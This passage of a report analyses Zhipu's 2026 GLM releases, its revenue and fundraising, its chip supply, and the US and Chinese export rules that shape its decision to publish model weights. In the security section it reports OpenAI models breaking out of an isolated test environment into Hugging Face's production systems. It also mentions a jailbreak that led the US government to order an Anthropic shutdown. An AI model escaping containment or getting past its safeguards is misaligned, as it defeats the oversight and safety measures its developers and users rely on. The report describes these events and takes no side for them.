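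But once a flaw is found, someone has to write a fix, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that missed the update. Organisations with few technical staff may gain little from learning about more flaws. The argument that open release helps defenders is weaker still for biology, where they have no equivalent of an overnight software update. How much open release helps or harms security therefore depends on the ability in question, which is a reason to test each one before publishing the weights.

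### The ZCode dispute

In September 2026, Zhipu faced a dispute over the protection of customers' data in ZCode, a programming tool whose third version it had launched on the same day as GLM-5.2. According to 字母榜, ZCode can read a whole software project, use the command line and a browser, edit files and run tests. This gives it access to any trade secrets or passwords in the project, so users have to trust Zhipu with them.

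Zhipu apologised for how it had handled data, completed a set of corrections and then published ZCode's source code, according to TechNode's *Zhipu open-sources ZCode after data dispute and plans no-retention controls for MaaS* (2026). The report does not describe the original complaint or how many users it affected, so it is hard to judge how serious the lapse was.

Zhipu also announced that API customers who apply and are approved can have their requests and the model's answers used only for the current request and not stored afterwards. China Daily's *Zhipu AI ramps up efforts for data privacy* (2026) calls this one of the strictest arrangements from a major Chinese provider. According to the state-owned newspaper, the commercial reason is that storage rules can determine whether a bank with client records or a technology company with private code lets its staff use a model at all.

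Outsiders can check one of the remedies. Programmers can read the published code to see what ZCode sends from a user's computer, but not what Zhipu's servers keep. The storage option has exceptions for uploaded files, batch requests, and information that Zhipu retains for legal, security or abuse-prevention reasons. The last exception has a safety purpose, since a company without records would struggle to investigate misuse of its service. TechNode does not report the length of the "defined period" during which Zhipu may keep such data.

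## The pledge on short-term income and what pays for the plan

In the first half of 2026 Zhipu lost more than two yuan for every yuan it earned, so investors are paying for most of the Touch High plan. Tang's pledge not to pursue short-term income from applications still leaves room for Zhipu to earn money from customers. Since July it has raised prices, opened new sales channels and reported rapid growth in customer spending.

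### What Zhipu still sells

Developers pay Zhipu by the token when they use its models through the API. Subscribers to the GLM Coding Plan pay by the month, quarter or year. Banks, government bodies and state-owned companies that want to keep their data in-house often pay Zhipu to set up a model on their own servers. In each case Zhipu sells the model, and the customer decides what to do with it. If "applications" in the July memo means finished products built on a model, the pledge covers none of these sales.

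On 15 June, less than four weeks before the memo, Zhipu also told investors through the Hong Kong exchange that GLM-5.2 should increase the use of its API and open platform, according to Caijing's *智谱推出最新一代旗舰模型GLM5.2* (2026). Tang's letter did not withdraw that forecast.

Tang returned to the subject when Zhipu presented its half-year results on 31 August. According to STAR Market Daily's *智谱业绩会* (2026), he said that the commercial value of AGI equals the upper limit of intelligence multiplied by the number of tokens consumed. The newspaper explains that the limit determines what a single task is worth, and token use reflects how many tasks customers hand over. On this view, Zhipu earns more whenever its model improves or customers send it more work, whoever builds the product on top. Research and API sales then support each other, while other companies build the applications.

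Zhipu does sell some things that look like applications, though. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports that its revenue from agents for companies rose from 13.7 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 55.6 million a year later. That was about 6% of total revenue. Its programming tool, ZCode, is also a finished product. Zhipu says it is moving from selling models to selling API calls, then subscriptions, and finally the results of whole tasks. Selling finished results is an application business by most definitions, so the pledge describes Zhipu's position in July better than its stated direction.

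The pledge probably matters most in fields such as law, finance and education, where 李 reports that Zhipu has no large-scale revenue yet. Tang's letter gives staff a reason not to build a product for each of these fields, as a company in a hurry for income could do.

### From installations to tokens

Local installations brought in 534 million yuan in 2025, or 73.7% of revenue, and cloud services the remaining 190 million, or 26.3%. Hayward (2026) explains in *模型刚和OpenAI坐一桌，智谱的钱又不够花了* that relying on installations has a drawback, because Zhipu's income from them usually doesn't grow with use. Zhipu negotiates a contract, adapts the model, delivers it and books most of the revenue when the customer accepts the work. An API customer, however, pays more as use grows, and one hosted model can serve many thousands of customers.

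Within six months the proportions had more than reversed. Caixin's *智谱上半年营收9.54亿元增400% 8月ARR为16亿美元* (2026) reports that the API and open platform brought in 86.5% of revenue in the first half of 2026.

| Million yuan | First half of 2025 | All of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 724 | 954 |
| API and other cloud services | 29 | 190 | 825 |
| Local installations | 162 | 534 | 129 |
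| Gross margin | 50% | 41% | 26.4% |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 3,180 | 2,131 |
| Net loss | 2,360 | 4,718 | 2,072 |

STAR Market Daily gives 162 million yuan for local installations in the first half of 2026, but that is the figure for the first half of 2025. It also reports a 20.5% fall, which brings the 2026 figure to about 129 million yuan, the amount Caixin reports.

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing a service, which for a hosted model is mostly computing. Zhipu's overall gross margin fell because the company now sells much more of its less profitable service. But the API business's gross margin rose from slightly below zero to 24.6%.

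The smaller net loss is less encouraging than it looks. Before the January listing, Zhipu had issued financial instruments to investors and had to record changes in their value as losses. Most of that paper loss disappeared when the instruments became ordinary shares, as 周 (2026) explains in *智谱上半年亏20亿，跑天猫卖Token能解盈利困境么？*. Excluding such items, the loss grew from 1.75 billion to 1.96 billion yuan.

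The reason is research spending, which rose by about 540 million yuan compared with the first half of 2025, while gross profit rose by about 160 million, according to Huxiu's *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026). The extra gross profit covered less than a third of the extra research spending. Zhipu also cut its sales and marketing costs by 14.8% over the same period, which fits Tang's account of the company's priorities.

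### Higher prices and a very good August

Zhipu has charged more for its models all year. DoNews reports that the price of the Coding Plan rose by at least 30% from 12 February and that a discount for first-time buyers ended. Hayward writes that Zhipu increased API prices by 83% in the first quarter and use still grew by 400%. Zhipu had room to raise prices. Chang (2026) writes in *Zhipu AI's stock rockets after Chinese firm makes GLM-5.2 open source* that the Coding Plan cost about a tenth as much as Anthropic's premium plans when GLM-5.2 came out.

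Prices continued to rise after the July memo. Zhipu had been restricting sales of the Coding Plan but reopened them on 31 July at a higher price, as TechNode's *Zhipu's API User Base Nears 7 Million* (2026) reports, citing LatePost. Because Zhipu restricted sales and then charged more, it probably has more demand than computing power. By the end of August, the average API price was about 101% higher than at the start of the year, and customers were using more than 40 times as many tokens.

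Zhipu also says that serving a token cost about 80% less than at the start of the year, which is hard to reconcile with its reported gross margin of 24.6%. In 2025 the cloud business spent about 81 yuan to earn 100. If the price of the same tokens doubled and their cost fell by four-fifths, Zhipu would now spend about 16 yuan to earn 201, a gross margin of roughly 92%. Timing may explain part of the gap, since the price comparison runs to the end of August and the reported margin is an average for January to June. The cost and price figures may also cover different mixes of models. Either the margin will rise steeply in the second half of the year, or the 80% fall is a weaker guide to profit than it appears.

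Zhipu's API platform reached annualised revenue of US$1.6 billion in August, up from US$1 billion in early July. Zhipu calculated this figure by multiplying the platform's August revenue by 12, so customers have not paid it that much. August revenue was about US$130 million, or roughly 900 million yuan, by Huxiu's calculation, which is nearly as much as the whole company earned between January and June. Zhipu's managers also gave a more aggressive figure of over US$2 billion, based on one week's revenue multiplied by 52.

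August may have been unusual, because it was the first month after the Coding Plan went back on sale. But if it was typical and the API margin stayed at 24.6%, Zhipu would make about 220 million yuan of gross profit a month. That would cover more than 60% of its research spending in the first half, which averaged 355 million yuan a month. This would be a big improvement, but Zhipu has since raised money to spend much faster.

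### What free weights do to sales

Zhipu charges for API access to GLM-5.2, but its customers can also download the model's weights for free. 张 (2026), in Huxiu's *智谱开源GLM-5.2*, calls the free weights a funnel that draws in developers, some of whom will go on to pay for the API, the Coding Plan or a private installation.

The model's size is one reason the funnel can work. The full GLM-5.2 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and a small software company doesn't own machines that can run it. Such a company can read other people's tests of the downloaded model, try it through the API and pay only for what it uses. Free weights also reduce the risk of becoming dependent on Zhipu. If Zhipu closed its service or doubled the price again, the company could move to another host without rewriting its product around a different model. 张 compares this to insurance. Zhipu announced GLM-5.2 on the day Anthropic's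 strongest models became unavailable outside the United States, so customers had just seen that they could lose access to a model.

A large bank might decide differently, because it already has servers and engineers and can install the model without asking Zhipu. 张 expects such customers to bargain harder, since they no longer need to pay for the model itself. Zhipu then has to sell everything around it: on-site engineers, guaranteed repair times, adaptation to the bank's work, proof of regulatory compliance, and someone to hold responsible when the system fails. 张 also points out that Zhipu gave up a reason for customers to upgrade to more expensive subscriptions. It had reserved some of GLM-5.1's abilities for those subscriptions, but it offered GLM-5.2's million-token window in all of them.

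Other cloud companies may be a bigger threat than banks. A hosting company can download the weights and sell access to them without owing Zhipu anything under the licence. It can also undercut Zhipu, because it has no training costs to recover. Hayward notes that many foreign developers reach GLM-5.2 through marketplaces such as OpenRouter and Vercel, and that outsiders can't tell how much of their spending ends up with Zhipu. High worldwide use is therefore a poor guide to Zhipu's income.

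The half-year results offer some evidence for both sides. API revenue grew 28-fold even though Zhipu had published the weights of GLM-5 in February, so free weights did not stop people from paying. Revenue from general-purpose models installed on customers' machines fell by 54.6%, which is what 张 feared. But GLM-5.2's weights came out only two weeks before the end of the period and can't have caused much of that fall. Zhipu attributes the change to better models, which it says made customers more willing to pay per use.

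Zhipu has since found a way to earn money from at least one other host. According to a headline of 6 October listed beneath Yicai's *智谱跌超3%* (2026), Amazon's model-hosting service, AWS Bedrock, had added GLM-5.3 and would share revenue based on use. Yicai said that a cloud platform can save a model company from building its own sales network abroad. The headline does not include Zhipu's percentage, which greatly affects the deal's value.

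### Who pays for the research

Zhipu raised HK$4.9 billion after costs from its stock market listing in January. By 30 June it had spent more than 93% of this, according to Hayward, and HK$308 million was left. On 9 July Zhipu announced the sale of 19.78 million new shares at HK$1,588 each, 13% below the previous day's close. The buyers received 4.25% of the enlarged company, and Zhipu received HK$31.4 billion, more than six times what it had raised in January.

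Zhipu intends to spend the money by the end of 2027. That works out to about HK$1.8 billion (roughly 1.5 billion yuan) a month from the day the sale closed, more than four times its monthly research spending in the first half of 2026. The money is meant for more than research. Hayward's list of uses includes hiring and keeping researchers, buying or renting computing power and training the next model, but also repaying loans for earlier computing, making acquisitions and running the company.

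The high share price reduced the dilution of existing shareholders. Zhipu needed to issue fewer than 20 million shares in July, whereas it would have needed about 270 million to raise the same amount at the January issue price of HK$116.2.

HK$31.4 billion was soon not enough, and Zhipu raised more in September. 字母榜's headline puts the total at US$5 billion and 陈's puts it at 33.5 billion, which is about the same amount if 陈's figure is in yuan.

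In his interview with Fang, Zhang said he thought no single company was likely to take the whole market while the technology was still changing quickly (Geopolitechs's translation). A company that isn't first can then survive, but it has to keep paying for new models until the pace slows, which is a reason to expect the spending to go on for years.

### The planned Shanghai listing

Zhipu also wants to sell shares in mainland China, on the STAR Market, the Shanghai exchange's board for technology companies. It announced on 1 June that it hoped to raise 15 billion yuan there. Caijing's *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”，拟募资150亿元* (2026) gives the split:

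| Use | Billion yuan | Share |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose foundation models | 12 | 80% |
| Cloud platform for selling models | 2 | 13% |
| Working capital | 1 | 7% |

This plan, which Zhipu drew up before the July memo, already put research far ahead of the sales platform. Hayward says the projects run until 2030, well beyond the two years the memo covers.

A loss-making company needs a special route to list on the Shanghai exchange. On 17 June the exchange published guidance that lets developers of large AI models list before their revenue reaches a certain scale, provided they have a clear technical lead, a large potential market, the necessary official approvals and at least one model already in wide use. Shanghai Securities News's *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速* quotes a banker who supports the change. The banker's argument, which is close to Tang's, is that if the exchange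 insisted on profit or steady revenue, model companies would have to neglect research for quick earnings or go without mainland capital.

In the same article, Hu Yanping, a professor at the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, warns that listings by Zhipu and MiniMax would probably make it harder for teams to focus on technology at the expense of revenue. Investors who accept losses at the start will eventually want to see a working business.

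Before a company can apply to list, an investment bank has to coach its managers in the rules, and the regulator checks the result. Zhipu had reached that check by 17 June, and its shareholders approved the listing on 22 June. In early July some media reported that Zhipu had withdrawn. According to 可 (2026), in *智谱回应“A股上市辅导撤回”传闻*, the company replied on 7 July that this was seriously untrue and that the coaching was complete. The exchange still has to review the application, and the securities regulator has to register it. 可 (2026), in *智谱科创板IPO辅导状态变更为“辅导验收”；美图推出8款AI新品*, described both steps as uncertain. The completed coaching is the latest stage that can be confirmed, so the 15 billion yuan is still a plan.

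### Chips for customers and chips for training

US restrictions limit Zhipu's access to the best chips, even if it has the money to buy them. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce put the company on its Entity List, alleging that its research helped to modernise China's military. Suppliers now need a US licence to sell Zhipu any product covered by US export rules, including Nvidia's chips. Separate US rules limit which AI chips any company in China can buy.

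Zhipu now uses Chinese chips, at least to serve customers. TechNode reports that Zhipu had activated more than 50,000 of them by 12 August to meet rising demand. Its API then had nearly seven million registered users, about two million more than in early July. The cluster of more than 100,000 chips that serves GLM-5.3-Flash may include these 50,000, so adding the two figures could count some chips twice.

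Zhipu has not named the chip manufacturers. LatePost thought the chips might come from Huawei, Moore Threads and Hygon, according to *Zhipu AI presenta el GLM-5.3-Flash con 100 000 chips chinos*. The cost comparison with Nvidia systems is Zhipu's own. SemiAnalysis repeated it when commenting on the announcement and considered it a new challenge to Nvidia, but did not make its own measurement.

All of this concerns serving, which means answering customers' requests with a finished model. Training is harder to move to new chips. To serve a model, a company loads copies of it onto several small groups of chips and sends each request to whichever group is free. The groups work independently, so if one fails, a few users wait longer, and if the chips are slow, the company can add more.

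In pre-training, thousands of chips work on one copy of the model. Each processes some of the text and calculates how the weights should change. The chips must then combine their results before any of them can begin the next step, and they repeat this for weeks. One slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others, and small errors in calculation can build up. A cluster that serves millions of customers may therefore be unsuitable for training a new flagship model. In its announcement, Zhipu says only that Chinese chips can serve advanced models on a very large scale.

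The distinction is less sharp in reinforcement learning, because producing attempts at a task is much the same work as serving customers. Chinese chips could therefore take over a large part of this training. Their calculations would have to match very closely those of the chips that adjust the model, since a small mismatch once made GLM-5's training collapse. Chinese chips can also help indirectly, because every request they answer leaves more time for training on any Nvidia chips that Zhipu owns or rents.

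Scarce computing power also influences the design of the next model. At the August results call, Zhipu's managers said adding parameters was bringing smaller and smaller gains. They wouldn't reveal the size of the new base model, but said they wanted to avoid one too big to use in practice. A company with unlimited chips would have less reason to worry about size.

### Did the money come before the pledge?

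Tang's letter can be read as a result of the share sale, since Zhipu could afford to ignore quick income with HK$31.4 billion on its way. It can also be read as a way to attract capital, which is how several Chinese commentators read it.

The pledge probably did little to raise the July money, because Zhipu had fixed the number of shares and the price by 9 July, two days before the letter. Its shares rose by more than 10% that day, even though it was selling new ones at a discount and early investors had just become free to sell, so buyers were evidently already keen. At most, the letter could have reassured them before the sale closed. It may have been more useful later, since Zhipu raised money again in September and still hopes to raise more in Shanghai.

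Talk of AGI was not enough to impress investors. On 13 July, the first trading day after the founders of Zhipu and MiniMax had both written to their staff about AGI, MiniMax's shares fell by 17% and Zhipu's were almost unchanged, according to Jiang.

GLM-5.2 itself raised the share price much more. On 15 June, the first trading day after Zhipu announced the model and its plan to publish the weights, the shares rose by as much as 48% to HK$1,620, Chang reports. They gained another 12.62% on 17 June and 26.14% the next day, according to Caixin's *智谱科创板IPO辅导验收 新模型刺激市值破9300亿港元* (2026).

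Chang's figures imply a price of about HK$1,095 before the announcement. At that price, the shares sold in July would have raised almost HK$10 billion less. Other news also affected the price, including progress towards the Shanghai listing, but if GLM-5.2 accounted for only a tenth of the difference, it still added more to the proceeds of the share sale than all of Zhipu's customers had paid in 2025. Releasing a strong model for anyone to download may therefore be very good business for a company that funds itself by selling shares, even if it would be poor business for one that depends on sales to customers.

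Zhipu's behaviour only partly fits the idea that capital has freed it from the need for quick income. GLM-5.3-Flash costs US$0.15 per million input tokens and US$0.50 per million output tokens, about a tenth of the price of GLM-5.3. A company that wanted the most income this year might have charged more, though a low price can also attract many customers. Most of Zhipu's other decisions since July suggest that it wants to make sales. It raised the price of the Coding Plan, and on 2 September it opened a subscription shop on Tmall, Alibaba's online marketplace, as 周 reports. The agreement with Amazon followed in October, and one with the phone company China Mobile in November.

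Zhipu may need that income sooner than Tang expected in July. Its shares closed at HK$1,195 on 31 August but were trading at HK$491.4 on 30 October, according to Eastmoney's *智谱一度跌超10%* (2026), and at HK$329.4 on 24 November, according to National Business Daily's *港股大模型股高开低走 智谱震幅近20%* (2026). Neither of these short reports gives a cause or mentions a share split. If there was a split, the prices can't be compared directly. Without one, the shares had lost 79% of their value between the July sale and 24 November, but were still worth nearly three times the January issue price.

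After a fall of that size, selling shares to fund research dilutes existing shareholders much more. To raise another HK$31.4 billion at the November price, Zhipu would have to issue about 95 million shares and give the buyers roughly a sixth of the company, compared with 4.25% in July.

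## Why Zhipu publishes its weights

Free weights help Zhipu attract customers and investors, but Tang gives other reasons for publishing them. In a post on 13 June 2026, the day Zhipu announced GLM-5.2, he wrote that science should be global and that AGI should not be a privilege that somebody can revoke. Four weeks later, in the July memo, he argued that openness also makes AI more secure. The evidence for these claims varies in strength.

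### The US order of 12 June

On Friday 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Tang wrote his post within a day of the resulting shutdown. The order applied to people "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), and Fortune (2026) reported that it covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

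Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. It said it did this to make sure it complied, presumably because a company can't easily determine the nationality of everyone who sends it a request. Its other models stayed available.

According to Greenberg Traurig, a law firm summarising Anthropic's account, the government worried that a jailbreak might let users get around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with some cybersecurity tasks, such as finding flaws in software. The firm describes the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind. Anthropic complied but objected. In a statement quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Prompted to Take Down Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, it called the jailbreak narrow and argued that applying the same standard to every developer "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

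The Fable shutdown was temporary. By November Anthropic was offering the public a newer version, Fable 5.2, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked first on its index. But on 13 June customers could not know how long they would have to wait.

Zhipu published its announcement at 2:19 p.m. Beijing time on 13 June, according to 张, less than two hours after Fortune's report, which is timed at 12:25 p.m. Zhipu opened by saying that, when some frontier models had suddenly become unavailable, it chose to believe in another path. 张 saw this as an attempt to win the loyalty of developers alarmed by the loss. 张 also wrote that the American models had gone offline outside the United States, which is incomplete because American customers lost access too.

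The order explains Zhipu's wording better than its decision to publish. Zhipu had already published the weights of GLM-130B in 2022 and GLM-5 in February 2026, and GLM-5.1 already had an MIT licence. Two days after the announcement, Chang linked the release to a more gradual trend of Chinese companies pursuing users who had left the best American models because of rising prices.

### Open weights and open source

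Under the MIT licence, a translation company in Brazil could download GLM-5.2, train it further on its own documents, rename it and sell it. The company would owe Zhipu no fee, usage report or copy of its changes. The only condition is that it include the original copyright notice and licence text, as the software company Lushbinary explains in an article about GLM-5.1. The licence also excludes any warranty, so the company couldn't hold Zhipu responsible if the model mistranslated a contract.

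GLM-5.2's model card, as quoted by SemiAnalysis, advertises a licence with "no regional limits" and "technical access without borders". This is accurate for the weights, but Zhipu has not published everything that went into the model.

| Part of GLM-5.2 | Public? | What outsiders can do |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Yes, under the MIT licence | Run, test, change and sell the model |
| Methods | Partly, in the model card and the *GLM-5* report | Learn from the design and try parts of it |
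| slime, the reinforcement learning software | Yes | Train the model further |
| Training data | No | Only guess at what the model learned from |
| Full training system | No | Not repeat the training |

Nobody can rebuild GLM-5.2 from its weights the way a programmer can usually rebuild open-source software from its source code, because the weights are the result of training and don't include the data or methods that produced them. A researcher who suspects that the answers to a public test leaked into the training data, for example, can check whether the model recalls those answers suspiciously well, but can't search the data.

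"Open weights" is therefore the more precise term. Rogier Creemers, who studies China's digital policy at Leiden University, says in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence* (Zheng, 2026) that Chinese models in general are quite open in weight but slightly less open in source.

In a 23 July post on the social network Weibo, reported by the Chinese technology news site IT Home, Zhipu said that open source means more than open weights, because users can run the model themselves, call on it at any time and truly control it. This definition covers what users can do with a model after downloading it. It leaves out the ability to inspect or repeat how Zhipu made the model, which matters a great deal if the aim is global science.

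### Access that nobody can revoke

Tang's moral argument rests on a real difference between using a model through a service and having a copy of its weights. Customers of Fable 5 depended on Anthropic, which had to obey the US government. A company with a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own servers can keep using it without further permission from Zhipu, the US government or the Chinese government, even if Zhipu goes bankrupt.

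Customers who rent GLM-5.2 are also better protected than Fable's were, because they can switch to another host. Users also depend on chip suppliers. Zhipu says the model ran on Chinese chips from eight suppliers on the day of release, which gives users who can't get Nvidia's chips some alternatives.

The protection weakens as newer models come out. GLM-5.2 had two successors by the end of August, and a software company may not be able to stay with an old model for long once its competitors have moved to newer ones. Zhipu decides case by case whether to publish a model, and it has kept some closed, including GLM-4 in 2024 and the vision model GLM-5V-Turbo. GLM-5.2's licence does not oblige Zhipu to publish the next model. Tang's principle is about AGI, which Zhipu has not built, and he has made no binding promise to publish it.

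The claim about science has better evidence. GLM-5.2 selects earlier tokens with a method DeepSeek developed, so Zhipu has benefited from a competitor's openness. Other researchers have used GLM-5.2 to study training on very long texts and to test how well agents can train small models. They did not need Zhipu's approval and could publish results it might not like. This practical case for openness doesn't depend on whether anyone has a right to AGI.

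Other moral concerns also weigh against the moral argument for open release. An open release gives the model to people who would misuse it as well as to those an American order had shut out. Tang also says elsewhere in the July memo that AI should serve national strategy, and a government could decide that its strategy requires keeping the best models at home.

### Security through participation

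In Popa's summary of the memo, real security comes from broad participation, sharing and oversight rather than from technological barriers. This could work if outsiders find faults that the developer missed, or if defenders use the model to protect themselves.

Zhipu gave an example of the second in its post of 23 July. OpenAI had disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model broke out of an isolated test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's security team had more than 17,000 records of the attack to analyse. According to Zhipu, commercial closed models refused to help because the records contained working attack code and login credentials, so the team ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours, when it might have taken days, and the credentials never left Hugging Face's systems.

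This account comes from Zhipu and suits its interests very well, but the reasons Zhipu gives for using an open model are sound. In an emergency, a defender may be unable to wait for a company to approve an exception, or unwilling to send that company live passwords. In this case, the models that had broken in belonged to one of the leading closed suppliers.

The same case shows why the argument is incomplete. Neither a closed model nor GLM-5.2 can verify whether the person sending attack code is a defender. A closed model may refuse the request for that reason, but GLM-5.2 answered it. OpenAI and Anthropic deal with this by requiring organisations to register before using their models most capable of security work, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains. Registration would have solved the problem of refusals for Hugging Face, but it would still have had to send credentials to another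 company.

Open weights have also helped outsiders find faults, at least once. The US government's CAISI could test GLM-5.2 without asking Zhipu, and found that the model never refused during ten tasks that involved building attacks. But "participation" means less for weights than for ordinary open-source software. A programmer who finds a bug in public code can often see the faulty line and send a correction to the project's maintainers. GLM-5.2 has no such line to correct, because a fault in the model is spread over billions of numbers.

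Oversight also requires someone with the power to stop a release. Tang does not propose to give outsiders that power over Zhipu's models.

Zhipu was more cautious in August than Tang had sounded in July. GLM-5.3 had strong cybersecurity skills, and IT Home reports that Zhipu spent two extra weeks on safety tests before publishing the weights. The delay was sensible, but it also kept outsiders from the weights. If broad participation were enough by itself, Zhipu could have published the model at once and let outsiders look for problems. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes Zhipu's approach as temporary guardrails, in contrast to the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks gives a developer time to find and correct some faults, but once the weights are published, the delay offers no protection against faults the tests missed.

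### The models Zhipu has opened since

Tang's principles favored publishing GLM-5.2's weights, and so did the commercial argument that free weights attract users who later pay. Zhipu's later releases are a better test of those principles, because a company has the most reason to protect its most valuable models.

| Model | Weights published | Licence |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16–17 June 2026 | MIT |
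| GLM-5.3-Flash | 27 August | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August | Zhipu's own "glm-5.3" licence |
| GLM-5.4 | Not confirmed | None confirmed |

GLM-5.3-Flash was the most straightforward of the later releases. Zhipu first let people try it on public platforms under the name Ox Alpha, without identifying itself as the developer. According to TechNode's *Zhipu identifies Ox Alpha as GLM-5.3-Flash and releases model weights* (2026), it has 320 billion parameters, with 18 billion active for each token. It is less than half the size of GLM-5.2 and, unlike that model, accepts images and video. The earlier vision model in the GLM-5 series, GLM-5V-Turbo, was closed.

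Zhipu dropped the MIT licence for the larger GLM-5.3, whose model card lists a custom licence instead. Zixuan Li, the head of Z.ai, said that users could still run the model themselves, train it further and use it commercially. He said that only organisations with annual revenue above US$10 billion that planned to offer GLM-5.3 to others as a service would need a security review.

The licence is broader than Li's summary. The newsletter Interconnects reproduces the clause, which covers any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business and, together with its affiliates, has revenue above US$10 billion in any 12 consecutive months. Such a company must pass the review before using GLM-5.3 "for any commercial purpose". Read literally, this would include a cloud company that only wanted the model to help its own programmers. The clause also covers derivative works, so if the Brazilian translation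 company trained its own version of GLM-5.3, a large cloud company would need Zhipu's approval before hosting it.

The clause affects companies the size of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba, so most users will never notice it. It applies whatever a company's nationality, so it doesn't contradict the promise of access without borders. But Zhipu sets the scope and method of the review, which only has to be reasonable, and it can refuse to let the largest cloud companies use GLM-5.3.

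Zhipu calls this a security measure, but the conditions fit a commercial purpose better. Neither a criminal group with a rented server nor a small host with no safety staff needs a review. The companies that do need one are generally experienced in security, and they could take the most business from Zhipu by hosting its model cheaply. Zhipu reportedly agreed in October to share revenue with Amazon for hosting GLM-5.3. There is no evidence that the clause helped bring about that agreement, but it would have given Zhipu something to bargain with, which the MIT licence did not.

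Zhipu has therefore kept its commitment to openness for individual developers, researchers and nearly all companies, at least through August. But it has not offered its best model to the biggest cloud companies on the same terms as everyone else.

GLM-5.4 is harder to judge. Subscribers to the Coding Plan got access on 23 November, but TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026) mentions neither published weights nor a licence. Zhipu may not have abandoned open releases, since it also gave subscribers access to GLM-5.2 before publishing the weights and held back those of GLM-5.3. However, GLM-5.4 is the first of these models released under new Chinese export rules.

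### Beijing's talks with Zhipu

The Chinese government began considering its own limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models at about the time Zhipu released GLM-5.2. Reuters reported in early July that officials had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss such limits. The report, which The Straits Times carried as *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), also mentioned tougher penalties for stealing AI technology. Anthropic's Mythos had added to Beijing's concern about protecting the strongest Chinese systems.

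Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* says the Ministry of Commerce had been leading the talks since June. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. According to Trivium China's *China is still mulling model controls* (2026), the Financial Times reported later in July that the ministry was also consulting chip companies.

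Tang's memo of 11 July came a few days after the Reuters report. If he had heard about the talks his company attended, he knew that his own government was discussing technological barriers when he wrote that they do not bring security. He may have meant the passage for officials in Beijing as much as for those in Washington. That is a guess based on the timing, but it would explain why he discussed who should have access to AI in a letter about research priorities.

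President Xi Jinping soon supported part of Tang's case. At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, he called for "encouraging open-source development" and criticised the overuse of national security as a justification. Zheng reports that Chinese state media were promoting a similar message, that China doesn't pursue technological blockades. Creemers sees an economic motive as well, since foreign users of Chinese models become a market for other Chinese technology.

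Xi's speech did not end the ministry's work, but it made a ban on open releases more awkward. China was inviting other countries, mostly poorer ones, to join a new international AI organisation, and downloadable models were part of what it offered them. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) points out that stopping foreigners from downloading weights would make Chinese models less attractive and could reduce their global popularity.

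### The export rules of October

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to China's export control list. Most of the rules would affect Zhipu only if a model contains one of the listed technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, says most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

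| What reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Access through an API, website or app | Does not count as exporting the technology |
| Technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| New open-source release of restricted technology | Simplified licensing |
| Restricted model on the company's own cloud servers abroad | May qualify for automatic licensing |
| Core technology of models trained on the state's key sensitive data | Export prohibited |

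Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports the prohibition in the last row. The prohibition also covers agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems. A general model like GLM-5.2 does not obviously belong in either group. In any case, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 were already public, so the draft would not affect copies that foreigners have downloaded.

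The draft regulates the transfer of models that users can keep, but not access that a company or government can later cut off, such as an API. That permanence is Tang's reason for publishing models, but it gives Beijing a reason to control them, because it can't take a published model back.

A temporary registration rule took effect on the same day, while the draft was still open for comment. Companies have to register before they send covered technology abroad, including when they license it for use overseas (EconoTimes, *China Proposes Export Controls on 23 AI Technologies in Wider Draft*, 2026). DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 23 October (*China won't stop its AI from going global*, 2026). MiniMax told the Hong Kong exchange that its registration covered the open release and foreign licensing of some recent models and some it expected to release (钛媒体, *MINIMAX：完成近期已发布及预期将发布模型的商务部技术出口登记手续*,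 2026). Neither report of these registrations mentions Zhipu.

These first cases suggest that registration can be quick, since both companies finished within about a week. In 凤凰网's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a securities analyst argues that the rules make it clearer how to take general-purpose open models abroad, even as China tightens control of its most sensitive technology. The founder of an AI start-up adds that small companies previously had to guess what the law allowed and often held back from foreign business. Both comments are plausible, but two approvals in the first week are weak evidence of how officials would treat a model with much stronger cyber skills.

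Public comment on the draft closed on 15 November. A person familiar with the discussions told Reuters that China could finish the rules before 2027, although the official notice gives no date. Until then, Zhipu would probably have to register before publishing GLM-5.4's weights if the model contains a covered technology. It would not have to register to sell access to the model abroad through the API. Zhipu could therefore keep its foreign customers even if the government became stricter about registration, but they would be using a model that somebody else could switch off, as Anthropic's customers were on 12 June.

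## Whether open models are catching up with closed ones

Around the start of July 2026, Zhipu researcher Zheng Qinkai reportedly told the news agency EFE that the gap between open and closed models was shrinking very fast. Six months earlier, Tang had told a Beijing conference that China's gap with the United States might be growing. Most outside estimates from the first half of 2026 put the best open models about four months behind. The lag shrank whenever a strong open model came out, then grew again when the next closed one was released.

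### Zheng's claim and Tang's doubts

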